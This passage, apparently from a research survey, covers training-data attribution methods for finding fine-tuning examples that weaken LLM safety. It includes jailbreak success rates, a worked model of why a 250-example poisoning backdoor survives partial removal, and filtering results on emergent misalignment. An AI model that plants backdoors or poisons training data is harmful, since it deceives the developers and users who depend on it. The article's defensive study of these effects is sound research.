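| Llama Guard | 82.50% | 66.75% |
| GradSafe (gradients) | 77.50% | 65.00% |
| He and colleagues' score (gradients) | 79.25% | 55.50% |
| LARF (activations) | 81.50% | 9.50% |
| DataShield (activations) | 91.00% | 2.00% |

With the first three methods, even the examples ranked safest were worse than random ones. These rankings seem to reflect some other property, such as length or format, and a dataset drawn entirely from either extreme of that property can be harmful.

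The effect was smaller when the researchers removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. The attack success rate rose from 11.00% before fine-tuning to 61.75% without a filter, 52.00% with He and colleagues' score and 32.50% with DataShield. The paper does not report how much removing a random 20% would have helped. Neither this paper nor Reddy and colleagues' compares DataShield with SimpleLoRIF, so we can't say which is better.

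The two papers also found different kinds of risky data. The examples *DataShield* ranked as risky were often open-ended questions with long answers, while Reddy and colleagues' filter favoured direct tasks. One list of risky formats may therefore not apply to every dataset and model.

A third approach compares parameter changes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. Subtracting the original parameters from each copy's gives a danger direction and a safety direction. The paper's method, SQSD, then computes how a single training step on an example would change the parameters. In each part of the model, it scales this change to length 1 and subtracts its similarity to the safety direction from its similarity to the danger direction. Without the scaling, short responses tended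 to score too high. SQSD still requires a gradient for every example, but its reference directions come from a whole training run instead of one step.

### Whether high scores find the right examples

A high score could reflect something that merely accompanies the behaviour, such as a shared subject. Testing this requires data in which researchers know where a behaviour comes from. Sindlinger and colleagues created such data in three steps:

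1. Find all training sentences with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself" or a statement about a country's capital.
2. Train one model with these sentences and one without them, and keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Check whether influence scores for these questions lead back to the sentences with the property.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. On average, examples with high attribution scores were relevant, but they did not always have the property being studied. How often they had it, and how else they were relevant, depended on the property, model size and attribution method. The researchers also cite a study of much larger models in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

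Some of the scores in this experiment compare two nearly identical sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Subtracting the influence on the wrong sentence from the influence on the right one should cancel what the two sentences share. He et al. apply the same principle to safety when they subtract refusal gradients.

Attribution methods often rank training examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, activations, embeddings from separate models or shared words. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on embeddings.

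The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used embeddings and the other used shared words.

This means a developer can't treat a low-compute embedding search as a substitute for gradient attribution, though it doesn't show which methods are right. Two gradient methods may also share the same errors, so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

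### Why removing one example can change nothing

If 250 examples teach the same backdoor, removing one barely changes the model because the other 249 still teach it. Each example therefore appears unimportant when tested alone, even though together they are the whole cause of the backdoor.

A model with one parameter shows the size of the problem. Let the probability of the backdoor behaviour be 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and let m poisoned examples and the rest of the data produce the total loss

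m · log(1 + e^(−θ)) + θ²/2

The first term rewards the behaviour and the second pulls θ towards zero. With 250 poisoned examples, the loss is lowest at θ = 4.10, where the probability is 98.4%. Removing one example lowers the probability by 0.005 percentage points. Multiplying this by 250 gives 1.3 points, but removing all 250 lowers the probability by 48.4 points, to 50%. The influence function correctly estimates the effect of removing one example, but the sum of the 250 scores is less than 3% of the effect of removing them all.

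Poisoned examples can also be hard to find from the final model's gradients. In this model, each poisoned example's gradient falls from 0.5 at the start of training, when θ is zero, to 0.016 at the end, because the model has almost finished learning it. Ordinary examples that the model still gets wrong could have much larger gradients. TracIn reduces this problem by summing over earlier versions of the model, and cosine similarity reduces it by ignoring the gradients' length.

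Even removing most of a group of harmful examples may have no visible effect. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results predicts an attack success rate of 86% with 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, 85% with 50 left, 66% with 25 and 7% with 10. A developer who correctly identified and removed 200 of the 250 would see almost no improvement after retraining, and might wrongly conclude that the attribution had failed.

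Ordinary data can have a similar threshold. Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. At first the parameters moved quickly in the danger direction, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. The damage an example does therefore depends on how far earlier examples have already moved the model, and a score computed for that example at the starting point can't reflect this.

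Scoring whole groups of examples would be better but takes a lot of compute. *Influcoder* describes a method called AirRep, which learns from the results of thousands of small training runs to predict the combined effect of a set of examples.

### Retraining as the check

Retraining without the suspected examples is the most reliable test of an attribution, provided that the developer also retrains with the same number of examples removed at random, for comparison. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran this test for seven behaviours of a model based on OLMo-3-7B. They ranked 25,000 fine-tuning examples with a language-model judge, EK-FAC and two kinds of activation score, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

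For most of the behaviours, removing the examples that the methods selected worked no better than removing examples at random. For instance, only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase telling users that their feelings are valid, but removing 10% of the data with any of the methods did not make the model say this less. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours, although some were weaker. Rosser and Lee think that the model had already learned most of them as part of a general assistant persona before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning data could bring this persona out. Another possible explanation is that the signal is spread across all the data.

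Refusal was the exception. It weakened when the examples selected by the judge or by one of the activation scores were removed. Training on coding problems alone did not produce refusal, but adding the selected examples to those problems restored it. This fits the SafeTulu results, which also concern refusals.

Rosser and Lee tried the same methods on emergent misalignment, with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the half of the data that it ranked worst.

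| Selection | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe (a classifier on activations) | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge performed best by a wide margin on the risky financial advice, but it was of little use on Tulu 3. A reader can see that the financial advice is risky, whereas little in Tulu 3 looks harmful. A developer can therefore use a judge first and then use gradients to find what the judge can't recognise. The judge missed 163 risky examples, but training on the filtered data produced no measurable misalignment, so this behaviour evidently takes more examples than some backdoors do.

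Luo and colleagues found that deleting influential examples can be a poor test of their importance. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples expected to most strengthen or weaken refusals in OLMo2-7B. The model's safety score on HarmBench was 84.1% with the original data. Doubling the weight of the examples expected to strengthen refusals lowered the score to 81.6%, and doubling the weight of those expected to weaken refusals raised it to 86.3%, the opposite of the expected effects. Deleting examples had similarly small and inconsistent effects.

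Changing the responses in the examples had a much larger effect. When Luo and colleagues kept the prompts that supposedly strengthen refusals but replaced the responses with compliant ones, the score fell to 41.6%. Doing the same to random examples lowered it only to 63.1%. The influence scores therefore helped locate examples where changing the response had an unusually large effect, even though they did not predict the effect of deleting examples or giving them extra weight. Replacing the same responses with refusals raised the score slightly, to 85.9%, but made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

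These results may not contradict SafeTulu, which removed 20% of the data instead of 2.5%. A developer who wants to check an attribution can do the following:

1. Remove the highest-scoring examples at several sizes, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, since small removals may leave enough of a group to teach the behaviour.
2. For each size, remove the same number at random from another copy of the data.
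3. Retrain each version at least three times from the same starting model, with the same settings.
4. Measure the behaviour, performance on ordinary tasks and refusals of harmless requests.
5. Add the removed examples to unrelated data and train on the mixture, to see whether they can produce the behaviour by themselves.

The random comparison and the repeated runs are both important because removing a random 20% of the data raised Qwen's average GCG success rate from 47.7% to 52.0% in the SafeTulu experiments. A four-point difference between two single runs could easily be chance.
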